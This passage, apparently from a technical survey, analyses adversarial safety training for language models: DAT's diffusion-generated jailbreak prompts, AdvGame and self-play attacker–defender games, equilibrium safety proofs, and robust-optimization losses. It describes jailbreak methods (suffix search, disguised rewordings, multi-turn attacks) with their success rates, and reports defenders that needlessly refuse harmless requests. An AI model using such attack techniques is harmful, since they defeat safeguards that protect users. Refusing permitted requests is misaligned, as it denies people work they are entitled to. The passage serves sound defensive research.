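Three of the attackers succeed about equally often, but the number of distinct kinds of attack they produce ranges from 3 to 134. The asymmetry after fine-tuning suggests that the newer attacker covers most of what the older one finds, but not the reverse. The defender had only 1.5 billion parameters, and attack success does not count needless refusals, so the near-zero rates in the last column could be partly due to the defender refusing too much.

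### Distributional Adversarial Training

All of these attackers have to discover which prompts lead to harm. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), the method that Hu and colleagues propose in *Closing the Distribution Gap*, begins with the harmful reply and works backwards. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of prompts x that come before a reply y in real text is

q(x|y) = q(x) q(y|x)/q(y)

This distribution is an exponential tilt of ordinary prompts at temperature 1, with log q(y|x) as the loss. Because q(y|x) describes how text in general continues rather than how the defender replies, the resulting prompts should reveal weaknesses that many models share.

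Most language models write from left to right, so they cannot easily sample a prompt to fit a given reply. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills in the gaps in any order, so it can hold the reply fixed and generate the words before it. Hu and colleagues took harmful replies from a benchmark and used one such model, LLaDA-8B, to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour. They ran every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had a judge score the replies, and kept the 16 prompts for each behaviour that drew the most harmful replies, which gave 1,600 training prompts. Keeping the top 1.6 percent puts these prompts log(1000/16) ≈ 4.1 nats from the generator's own distribution.

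The defender then trains on these prompts with added embedding perturbations:

min_θ E_{x,y}[max_δ {log p_θ(y|x + δ) − log p_θ(refusal|x + δ)}] + λ × drift

The first part follows the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. The drift term is a KL divergence that keeps the defender close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues do not limit the size of δ, so only the number of gradient steps restricts the search. DAT thus combines new prompts from the generator with small local changes that no generator would produce.

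The table gives attack success rates on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful behaviours. In the last column, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeded, including a plain request.

| Training | Suffix search | Model-written rewordings | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
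| *MixAT* | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT needs both diffusion prompts and perturbations, because training on diffusion prompts alone leaves the model vulnerable to random variations, and training on perturbations alone leaves it vulnerable to diffusion prompts. Combining them reduced the rate at which any attack succeeded to 36 percent, compared with 77 percent for *MixAT*, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 18 and 75 percent. DAT reduced helpfulness about as much as training on perturbations alone did on Llama3-8B, and somewhat more on Qwen.

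Nearly all of DAT's lead comes from one attack, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. The other attacks together broke at most 10 percent of the behaviours for MixAT and at least 8 percent for DAT. The experiment shows that earlier methods leave a large region of readable, effective prompts uncovered, but not that DAT is better against attackers who search in some other way.

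Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama3-8B from 54 to 22 percent, with little change in helpfulness. The attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against the model in the table, which was somewhat more willing to answer harmless requests. A single prompt per behaviour leaves out most ways of asking for it, and each further prompt extends the defender's effective training support.

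Training prompts also need to be effective against the target model. Hu and colleagues trained another model on the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000. At equal helpfulness, it resisted only 39 percent of diffusion attacks, compared with 78 percent for the model trained on the 16 most effective ones. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46 percent. They conclude that training prompts must come from the region where real harmful prompts are common. The comparison shows that choosing prompts with a high loss helps, but it doesn't show whether they need to resemble what people write, because both sets came from the same generator and the filter sorted them by their effect on the target model.

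### The fidelity assumption

That resemblance is the main assumption behind DAT's theoretical bound. Suppose that the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and that the total variation distance between the real prompts for a reply and the generated ones is at most ε, averaged over harmful replies. Then

|average loss on real prompts − average loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

The proof takes one step, since the two distributions differ by a total of 2ε across all prompts and each difference is weighted by at most M. For a loss between 0 and 1, the total variation bound from the previous section is half as large, limiting the difference to at most ε.

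Nobody has measured ε, and it may be large because small differences in style add up over a whole prompt. Suppose that 2 percent of the words in real prompts are slang, misspellings or other forms that the generator never uses. If these forms occur independently, 64 percent of 50-word prompts contain at least one of them, so ε is at least 0.64 and the bound is too loose to be useful. The defender might still handle these prompts well, but that would be due to generalization, which total variation does not capture.

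The bound also describes a simpler procedure than the one Hu and colleagues used. It compares real prompts with the generator's full output, but DAT trains on a filtered sample of 1,600. DAT also takes its harmful replies from a benchmark, whereas the bound assumes replies as they occur in the world. The bound requires a loss of at most M, but the training loss contains log-probabilities, which have no natural upper limit.

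A developer with a record of real harmful prompts could check whether ε is large. If a classifier distinguishes real prompts from generated ones with accuracy a, given equal numbers of each for the same replies, then ε is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 80 percent would imply an ε of at least 0.6. The test cannot show that ε is small, because a classifier that fails to separate the two sets may be too weak.

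## When the attacker's distribution changes the trained model

An attacker may write one prompt a thousand times as often as another. If the defender could choose its reply to each prompt separately, this difference would have no effect on which replies are best. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the defender gives reply y to prompt x, and let c(x, y) be the cost of that reply, which is high for harmful replies and for needless refusals. Training on prompts from q minimizes

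Σ_x q(x) Σ_y π(y|x) c(x, y)

An unrestricted defender can minimize the inner sum for each prompt on its own by always giving the cheapest reply. The factor q(x) multiplies that sum, but as long as it is positive it doesn't change which reply is cheapest. Paulus and colleagues note that the defender's problem "decouples over x" in this way. It still does so when a KL penalty of weight β ties the defender to its original version π_ref, provided that training averages the penalty over the same prompts. The best defender is then

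π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(−c(x, y)/β)

and q does not appear in the formula.

Without the penalty, an unrestricted defender can reach the lowest possible loss on every prompt. No other defender can then have a lower average loss under any q, so the same defender solves the worst-case problem for every ambiguity set. Replacing p with a KL ball around p, or enlarging the ball, would not improve it. Only the support of the prompt distribution would matter, because training doesn't constrain replies to prompts that never occur.

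The attacker's weights matter if the penalty and the cost are averaged over different distributions. DAT, for example, penalizes drift only on ordinary prompts. If the penalty is averaged over p and the cost over q, the exponent becomes −q(x)c(x, y)/(βp(x)). If the attacker then writes a prompt ten times as often, the effect on the model's reply to it is the same as dividing β by ten for that prompt.

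### Why real defenders depend on the weights

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving one reply can make another worse. Suppose the defender in the running example can repair only one prompt type, reducing its loss to zero. Training on a fixed distribution q favours the type x that contributes most to the average loss, which is the one with the largest q(x)ℓ(x).

| Type | Nominal | KL worst case, radius 0.447 | Wasserstein worst case, radius 0.05 |
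|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.0180** | 0.0141 | 0.0180 |
| B | 0.0090 | 0.0105 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.0054 | **0.0768** | 0.0054 |
| D | 0.0009 | 0.0576 | 0.0009 |
| E | 0 | 0 | **0.0475** |

The three distributions lead to three different repairs. But if the defender could repair every type it was trained on, the nominal distribution and the KL worst case would both produce a defender that handles A to D and has learned nothing about E. The Wasserstein worst case would produce one that handles all five types.

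Finite training has a similar effect to limited capacity. In 30,000 training prompts, type D occurs about 30 times under the nominal distribution and 1,900 times under the KL worst case. If the defender needs 500 examples to learn to handle D, it sees enough of them only under the KL worst case.

Shared parameters also let the defender generalize, so training on B might repair E without any examples of E. The models that refused commands but accepted polite requests show that this can fail. A worst-case search selects prompts only by their loss, which is separate from how much training on them improves the defender's responses to other prompts.

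Even a defender with unlimited capacity depends on q when the same wording can express two intentions. In the system of Paulus and colleagues, the judge compares each reply with the original seed, while the defender sees only the attacker's rewording. They acknowledge in their appendix that the best reply depends on the hidden seed. Suppose that a harmful reply and a needless refusal are equally bad, that 10 percent of seeds are harmful, and that the attacker gives 1 percent of harmful seeds and 1 percent of harmless seeds the same ambiguous wording. Then only 10 percent of prompts with that wording come from harmful seeds, so the defender should answer. If the attacker learns to disguise half of the harmful seeds this way, the harmful share rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or 85 percent, and the defender should refuse. If real users' prompts still resemble the first mix, refusing that wording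 is wrong for 90 percent of the users who use it.

### Safety at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealized version of Self-RedTeam, their self-play system. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, with exactly 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker tries to minimize this reward. The guarantee is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender replies safely to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends.

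The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender's reply to some prompt x₀ is unsafe. An attacker that always sent x₀ would reduce the reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the reward at equilibrium is −1. The defender could then refuse every prompt and earn 0, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot improve.

This argument treats the reply to each prompt as fixed. *MAGIC* (February 2026) points out that when replies are random, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is non-negative. On a prompt the attacker never sends, a defender could give a harmful reply worth −1 one time in six and safe replies worth 0.2 otherwise, and the average would still be zero.

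*MAGIC* therefore uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's strategy to be optimal after every possible prompt. If each prompt has at least one reply, such as a refusal, with a reward of zero or more, then the best reply also earns at least zero. Sometimes giving a worse reply would lower the defender's average reward, so every reply it gives with positive probability must be a best reply and therefore safe.

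This second proof does not depend on the attacker, because the definition of equilibrium already requires an optimal reply to each prompt separately, including prompts with probability zero. This is the decoupled optimum without the condition on support. Training on sampled prompts cannot enforce that requirement on prompts the attacker never writes, so the theorem describes a perfect defender but does not show that the training loop will produce one.

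The first proof does depend on the attacker, which must be free to send the same prompt every time. In Self-RedTeam's training, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 keeps the attacker close to its starting model. If a 50-token prompt has probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under that model, always sending it produces a divergence of 115 nats and so a penalty of 1.15. The attacker gains only 1 by lowering the defender's reward from 0 to −1, so the deviation the proof depends on is no longer worthwhile.

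An exact equilibrium could still be safe. The optimal penalized attacker is an exponential tilt, which gives some probability to every prompt that its reference can produce, and an unrestricted defender would reply optimally to all of them. The penalty instead weakens the pressure on a defender that is close to the optimum. Against an unrestricted attacker, failing on any one prompt costs the defender the full amount. Suppose that it always fails on prompts with total reference probability v and never fails elsewhere. The penalized worst case is then

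τ log(1 + v(exp(1/τ) − 1))

When v is one in a million and τ = 0.2, this is 0.00003, which is too small to detect in a noisy training run. At τ = 0.01 it is 0.86, but a failure on the 50-token prompt alone would still add only about three billionths.

The assumption that refusal is always safe can also fail. Both systems' training rewards penalize refusing a harmless request, and the total can be negative if this penalty exceeds the reward for harmlessness. Liu and colleagues treat their additional rewards, for correct format and for preserving the seed's intent, as limits on which attackers and defenders the game allows. The guarantee then covers only the allowed attackers, which amount to an ambiguity set. These limits also exclude defenders that refuse harmless requests, including the refuse-everything defender in their own proof. A defender that refused only harmful prompts could replace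 it, but a prompt does not always reveal its intent, as with the ambiguous wording above.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, and they stop training after 200 steps. *MAGIC* gives the attacker and defender separate parameters. It first trains the attacker on examples of 20 kinds of rewriting, with reasoning that another model wrote for each example, and then updates the defender and attacker in alternation. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the success rate of disguised requests from WildGuardTest from 36.5 to 2.3 percent. The defender was still vulnerable to other attacks. An adaptive attack that builds its own library of strategies succeeded 54.7 percent of the time, down from 75 percent, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded on 85.4 percent of harmful requests, down from 94.9 percent.

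### Yes-or-no losses

For some losses, the worst-case and average objectives have the same minimizer even when the defender's capacity is limited. Hu and Hong proved this for KL balls and losses of 0 or 1, and *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to balls defined by any f-divergence. As in the earlier two-outcome calculation, the worst-case loss depends on the model only through its overall failure rate, and rises with that rate until the loss reaches 1.

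Beyond that point, the objective has the same value for models with very different failure rates. For example, in a KL ball of radius log 100, a model that fails on 1 percent of cases and one that fails on half of them both have a worst-case loss of 1.

Whether this applies to a yes-or-no harm judge depends on whether the ball covers prompt–reply pairs or prompts alone. The table compares the worst cases of two defenders over KL balls of radius 1. The first defender has a 3 percent chance of giving a harmful reply to each prompt. The second always gives a harmful reply to 2 percent of prompts and never to the rest.

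| Defender | Average failure rate | Ball over prompt–reply pairs | Ball over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails evenly | 3% | 47.8% | 3% |
| Fails on a few prompts | 2% | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The second defender has the lower average loss, and it also has the lower worst-case loss when the ball contains distributions over prompt-reply pairs. When the ball contains distributions over prompts alone, the first defender does better, because its expected loss is the same on every prompt and the adversary can't raise it by changing the prompt distribution. The ball over prompts describes an attacker better, since an attacker chooses the prompts but not the defender's random replies.

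The equivalence holds again if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, because each prompt's loss is then 0 or 1. It also nearly holds when users can retry. On any prompt, the first defender has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. If the loss counts a prompt as broken when any of many replies is harmful, the first defender is worse under both objectives.

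Training normally uses a smooth loss in place of the yes-or-no one, but this makes less difference than one might expect. For a KL ball, the robust gradient at a given temperature is proportional to

Σ_i exp(ℓ_i/τ) ∇ℓ_i = ∇ Σ_i τ exp(ℓ_i/τ)

so robust training is ordinary training with an exponentiated loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues prove a general version, in which every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. They also show that, with common classification losses and an unrestricted classifier, robust training can yield the same predictions as the best classifier for the original distribution. A steeper loss can still change what a limited model learns, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers.

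Their remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole categories of examples, keeping the mix within each category fixed. A category's failure rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the equivalence no longer holds. They tested this on linear classifiers with a KL radius of 0.5. On Adult, a dataset of census records, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3 percent, rising to 30.4 percent under the worst shift between the two classes. The unrestricted ball gave 15.4 and 30.4 percent, while reweighting whole classes gave 18.7 and 19.1 percent. For safety training, the categories could be kinds of harm or styles of disguise, if the developer knows which of these are likely to change.

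### Weights that fade during training

Reweighting may also have little effect because a large model can fit all its training data. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyse methods that change the weights of training examples, including most forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training, which minimizes average loss. They cite earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues with group DRO, which raises the weights of groups with high loss. Without regularization, group DRO's performance on test data eventually fell to the level of ordinary training.

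The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ_i q_i x_i (θ_t·x_i − y_i)

where x_i is an input vector, y_i its target and η the learning rate. Every step adds a combination of the input vectors, whatever the weights q_i are. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one solution that fits all the data can be reached from a given starting point by adding such combinations. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero must therefore end at that solution.

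Suppose two examples have perpendicular inputs of length 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first error shrinks by 9 percent per step and the second by 1 percent. After 100 steps, the first is almost gone, while 37 percent of the second remains. After 1,000 steps, both are below 0.01 percent of their starting values, and the trained model is nearly the same whichever example had the larger weight.

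Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that every example's weight settles at a positive value. Penalizing the size of the parameter changes does not help unless the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues illustrate the linear result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights that balance the digits, and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

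In classification, whether example weights affect the final model depends on the shape of the loss. When a model classifies an example correctly with margin m, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m) for large m. Multiplying that loss by 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 100 ≈ 4.6, which becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit. With a loss of 1/m, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, and this effect does not fade. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) uses losses like 1/m. It proves that the weights affect the final model for linear classifiers that fit all their data, and it reports improvements under distribution shift for neural networks. Direct preference optimization, which Paulus and colleagues use, has a logistic loss, so the effect of its weights could fade in long training.

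Safety fine-tuning rarely runs that long. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume training without early stopping, and that stopping early can preserve an advantage on some easy tasks. P-DRO's gains also depended partly on stopping at the right time. Weights also continue to matter when the defender doesn't fit its training data perfectly, and a KL penalty may prevent a perfect fit.

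According to Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so they recommend more data and better pretraining. Their theory gives more reason to expect an effect from an attacker that writes new prompts than from an adversary that reweights a fixed dataset, because only the attacker adds training examples.

### AdvGame

In AdvGame, a system by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker writes two rewordings of each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each rewording that preserves the seed's intent. A language model acting as judge chooses the better reply in each pair. For a harmless seed this is the more helpful reply, and for a harmful seed it is the better deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. The judge then compares the two rewordings using the better reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved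 defender. If only one rewording preserves the intent, it wins automatically. Both models learn from these choices, and versions of them with running averages of their parameters generate the prompts and replies for the next step.

In AdvGame, the judge swaps its two criteria when scoring the attacker, favouring compliance on harmful seeds and deflection on harmless ones. The attacker is therefore trained to find prompts whose intent the defender misjudges, which is a narrower goal than finding prompts with the highest loss. The game is not zero-sum because an attacker that gained from every loss of the defender could win with gibberish, as the first section explained.

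Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on plain seeds from the WildJailbreak dataset. The next table gives the attack success rates on four collections of disguised prompts, the share of disguised but harmless requests that the model answered, and the Arena-Hard score, which measures the quality of its answers to difficult ordinary requests. DAN is a collection of attack prompts that people shared online.

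| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100% | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
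| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, staying at 71.8 for Qwen and falling from 69.3 to 69.1 for Llama. But the Llama defender refused almost a third of the disguised harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to its weaker attacker, which wrote too few difficult harmless prompts for the defender to learn to answer them.

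AdvGame's defender was also tested against attacks that adapt to it. On Qwen, the success rates of two methods that repeatedly rewrite a request in readable language fell from 45.0 and 48.8 percent to 7.2 and 10.0 percent. The success rate of a search for suffixes, which are often unreadable, fell only from 61.6 to 25.3 percent. AdvGame's KL penalty keeps its attacker close to readable text, so the defender improved most on the kind of prompt it had trained on.

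### Coverage and worst-case search

To find out how much the attacker's training contributed, Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with an attacker trained only to format its output correctly. This attacker still wrote new rewordings of every seed but did not get better at defeating the defender. They also tested two other changes, using a judge that scores each reply separately and generating the data with the current models instead of the running averages.

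| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Attacker not trained to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Replies scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

With an attacker that was not trained to win, the method kept 99 percent of its improvement on HarmBench, 87 percent on WildJailbreak and 82 percent on DAN. Training on a broad range of rewordings with a good judge therefore produced most of the benefit, without a search for the worst ones. The other two changes each reduced the improvement more than this one did.

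But training the attacker did reduce the failures that remained, roughly halving the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and cutting it by almost a third on DAN. The decoupling argument would predict a benefit here for a real defender, since rare failures get few examples until an attacker makes them common. Part of the gain could also come from the defender refusing more often. We can't rule this out, because the ablation does not report how many disguised harmless requests each defender answered.

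*MAGIC* does report this in its own ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, and the result is quite different.

| Training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no rewriting | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

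Here the defender became most resistant when it trained on plain prompts, with no attacker to rewrite them, but it also refused half of the disguised harmless requests. It had apparently learned to treat any disguise as a sign of harm. Training on the frozen attacker's disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, corrected most of this error. Continuing to train the attacker made the defender more helpful but somewhat less resistant, so the harmless prompts that an attacker covers can matter as much as the harmful ones.

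Neither ablation completely separates coverage from search. Training the attacker changes how often each prompt occurs and also leads it to write prompts that the untrained attacker would almost never produce. One could separate the two effects by collecting a large set of prompts from the untrained attacker and resampling them in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). Any improvement over training on the original set would come from the weights alone, and any further improvement with a trained attacker would point to its new prompts.

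## How radius and temperature trade average loss against worst-case loss

An adversary that reweights prompts in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ) has one setting, the temperature τ. The table shows the effect of lowering τ in the running example with the defender held fixed.

| Temperature τ | KL from p | Weight on A and B | C | D | Loss under the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
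| 1 | 0.003 | 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.809 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.159 |
| 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.574 | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.332 |
| 0.1 | 4.71 | 0.103 | 0.278 | 0.620 | 0.728 |
| 0.05 | 6.75 | 0.00003 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.893 |

The loss hardly moves at first, rises steeply between τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, and then levels off near 0.90, the loss on type D. To see why, write t = 1/τ and differentiate the average loss under the tilted distribution:

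d/dt E_{q_τ}[ℓ] = Var_{q_τ}[ℓ]

Under p the variance is 0.0042, because 99 percent of prompts have a loss of 0.10 or less. As weight moves to C and D, the variance grows, which makes the weight move faster. At τ = 0.15 the variance is 0.131, about 31 times its value under p. Once nearly all the weight is on D, the variance shrinks again and the loss stops rising.

Types A and D have equal weight when 0.9 exp(0.02/τ) = 0.001 exp(0.9/τ), which gives τ = 0.88/log 900 ≈ 0.13. If D were a thousand times rarer, they would have equal weight at τ ≈ 0.064. A developer who tried only τ = 1 and τ = 0.5 could easily conclude that the temperature doesn't matter.

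### What the defender gives up

A stronger adversary changes the trained model only if the defender has a choice to make. Suppose a setting s, between 0 and 1, controls the defender's caution. Caution multiplies the losses on C and D by 1 − s, but it also causes needless refusals, which raise the loss on A to 0.02 + 0.04s². The loss on B stays at 0.10. Training at temperature τ selects the s that minimizes τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)].

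| Training | Caution s | Average loss under p | Variance under p | Loss on the hostile mix | Worst case, KL radius 0.447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.09 | 0.0330 | 0.0036 | 0.095 | 0.147 |
| τ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.0332 | 0.0031 | 0.091 | 0.139 |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.0379 | 0.0014 | 0.073 | 0.104 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.0443 | 0.0007 | 0.066 | 0.085 |

Going from average-loss training to τ = 1 raises the average loss by less than half a percent and cuts the variance by 12 percent. Going from τ = 0.2 to τ = 0.1 raises the average loss by 17 percent, while the worst case improves by less than it did in the previous step. The best defender depends on the expected traffic. If deployment alternates between the nominal distribution and the hostile mix, the τ = 0.2 defender beats the defender trained on average loss when the hostile mix occurs more than about 19 percent of the time.

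Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that for smooth problems with a concave reward (equivalently, a convex loss), a small amount of robustness generally reduces variance much more than it raises average loss. At the optimum for average loss, the slope of the average is zero, so moving the solution by a small amount proportional to 1/τ raises average loss by only about 1/τ². The slope of the variance is usually not zero there, so the variance falls by an amount proportional to 1/τ.

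Their examples fit this pattern. In a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 months of data, one robust setting reduced the variance by 42 percent and the expected utility by 0.07 percent. In a model that classifies breast tumours, a mild setting improved the average result by 1.1 percent and cut the variance by a third. But the theory does not cover strong adversaries, and in their experiments the benefits diminished as robustness increased. A language model's loss also isn't convex in its parameters, so the result is a reason to try mild settings first in safety training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will raise average loss only slightly.

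### A rule for small radii

The derivative above also gives a shortcut for the worst-case loss. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the loss under p. While t is small, the variance stays close to σ², so the adversary's loss is about μ + tσ². The KL divergence grows at rate t times the variance, so it is about t²σ²/2. Setting this equal to the radius κ gives t = √(2κ)/σ, and therefore

worst-case loss ≈ μ + √(2κσ²)

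Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a formula for any smooth f-divergence that divides κ by f″(1), the curvature of f at a ratio of one. For very small radii, the choice of f therefore only rescales the radius. The chi-square function (t − 1)² has curvature 2, so the formula becomes μ + σ√κ, matching the earlier result from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

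| KL radius | Rule | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 0.45 | 0.095 | 0.159 |
| 4.71 | 0.232 | 0.728 |

The rule soon becomes inaccurate here as the radius grows, because the losses are skewed, with many near zero and a few close to one. The next term in the expansion is κσS/3, where S is the skewness. For a normally distributed loss, S is zero and the rule is exact at every radius. In the running example S is 8.5, so the extra term is a tenth as large as the square-root term at κ = 0.0025 and equally large at κ = 0.25. Rare, severe failures skew the loss, so a developer who relies on the rule will underestimate the worst case in the situations that safety training is meant for.

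The rule's weights are inaccurate for the same reason. To first order, the likelihood ratio increases linearly with the loss. At a radius of 0.447, this approximation gives type D a ratio of about 14, but the exact ratio is 64.

The worst case depends on different features of the loss under other ambiguity sets. Gotoh and colleagues define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst case rises as the radius increases from zero. The table gives this rate per unit of √κ for KL and per unit of radius for the other sets.

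| Set | Sensitivity | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| KL | √2 × standard deviation | 0.09 |
| Total variation, on the support of p | Largest loss minus smallest | 0.88 |
| Ratio capped just above 1 | Average loss minus smallest | 0.013 |
| Mixture of p with its worst 1 percent | CVaR minus average loss | 0.60 |
| Wasserstein | Steepest rise per unit of distance | 0.85 |

Gotoh and colleagues warn that lowering one of these sensitivities can raise another, so that under a different ambiguity set the solution is more fragile than one from ordinary training. In the running example, caution greatly lowers the KL sensitivity. But if it leaves the loss on the rewording E at 0.95, the Wasserstein sensitivity stays at 0.85 for all four defenders, and adjusting the radius of a KL ball can't correct for a poor choice of set.

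### A fixed temperature is not a fixed radius

The tilt depends on losses only through the ratio ℓ/τ. If the defender halves every loss while τ stays at 0.1, the adversary's distribution is the same as it would be with the original losses at τ = 0.2.

| Defender's losses | KL at τ = 0.1 | Weight on D | Temperature that keeps the KL at 4.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.71 | 62% | 0.1 |
| Halved | 0.45 | 6.4% | 0.05 |
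| Quartered | 0.04 | 0.9% | 0.025 |

With a fixed temperature, the adversary therefore puts less weight on rare failures as training reduces the losses, whereas a fixed radius keeps 62 percent of the weight on D however small the losses become. The decline under a fixed temperature is smaller when training reduces some losses more than others. If the defender fixes only D, the KL at τ = 0.1 falls to 2.87 nats and most of the weight moves to C. An adversary with a radius of 4.71 would put almost all its weight on C.

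Either behaviour can be right, depending on the loss. When the loss is the probability of a harmful reply, a fixed temperature keeps the trade-off between harm and divergence constant, and it makes sense to stop concentrating on D once its loss is tiny. A fixed radius would keep magnifying differences that are mostly noise in the judge's scores. But if the loss is a training quantity with no natural scale, such as a difference of log-probabilities, a fixed temperature can concentrate the weights too strongly at the start of training and too weakly by the end.

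Attackers trained by reinforcement learning usually have a fixed KL weight, so their implied radius drifts in this way. Group-relative policy optimization partly cancels the drift because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Halving every loss then leaves the divided rewards unchanged, so a fixed KL weight behaves more like a fixed radius.

### Tilted empirical risk

A developer can use the same dial without training an attacker or naming an ambiguity set. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average loss over N examples with

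(1/t) log((1/N) Σ_i exp(tℓ_i))

For positive t, this equals the penalized worst case over reweightings of the N examples at temperature τ = 1/t. It approaches the average loss as t approaches zero and the largest loss as t grows. Li and colleagues prove that for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, raising t slightly from zero reduces the variance of the losses at the solution.

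The formula also works for negative t, which has no counterpart in worst-case training. A negative t gives less weight to examples with high loss, which is useful when many of them are mislabelled. At t = −5, the combined weight of C and D falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. A misjudged reply and a real failure can have the same loss, so the sign of t determines whether both get more weight or less. Li and colleagues therefore develop a hierarchical version for data with noisy labels and imbalanced classes.

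Strong tilts are harder to optimize. When each step uses the full dataset, the safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. For training on one random example at a time, the error bound of Li and colleagues contains the factor exp(2t × the range of the losses), which is about 40 million at τ = 0.1 and a range of 0.88. This factor illustrates how a few huge weights can make training erratic, but it comes from only an upper bound, and their solvers took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training.

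Batch size also limits the tilt. As with a whole dataset, n examples allow a divergence of at most log n. For a batch of 64 this is 4.16 nats, below the 4.71 nats in the table above. With one example the limit is zero. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025) note in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* that the tilted loss then reduces to the ordinary loss, since (1/t) log exp(tℓ) = ℓ.

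Their remedy is to drop the logarithm and minimize exp(tℓ)/t, so that each example's gradient is multiplied by exp(tℓ) regardless of the other examples in the batch. This multiplier can become very large when t is positive, and in one regression test they had to cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001. When they trained a classifier to find a rare class, a positive t found more members of the class but raised more false alarms, while a negative t missed about half the members.

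Li and colleagues instead compare each batch to a running estimate of the tilted loss, so a batch of hard examples produces a larger step than a batch of easy ones. For RP-DRO, Michel and colleagues also considered penalizing the adversary when a batch's total weight strays from its expected value. They preferred normalizing the weights exactly in each batch, which was generally more stable and had one fewer setting to tune.

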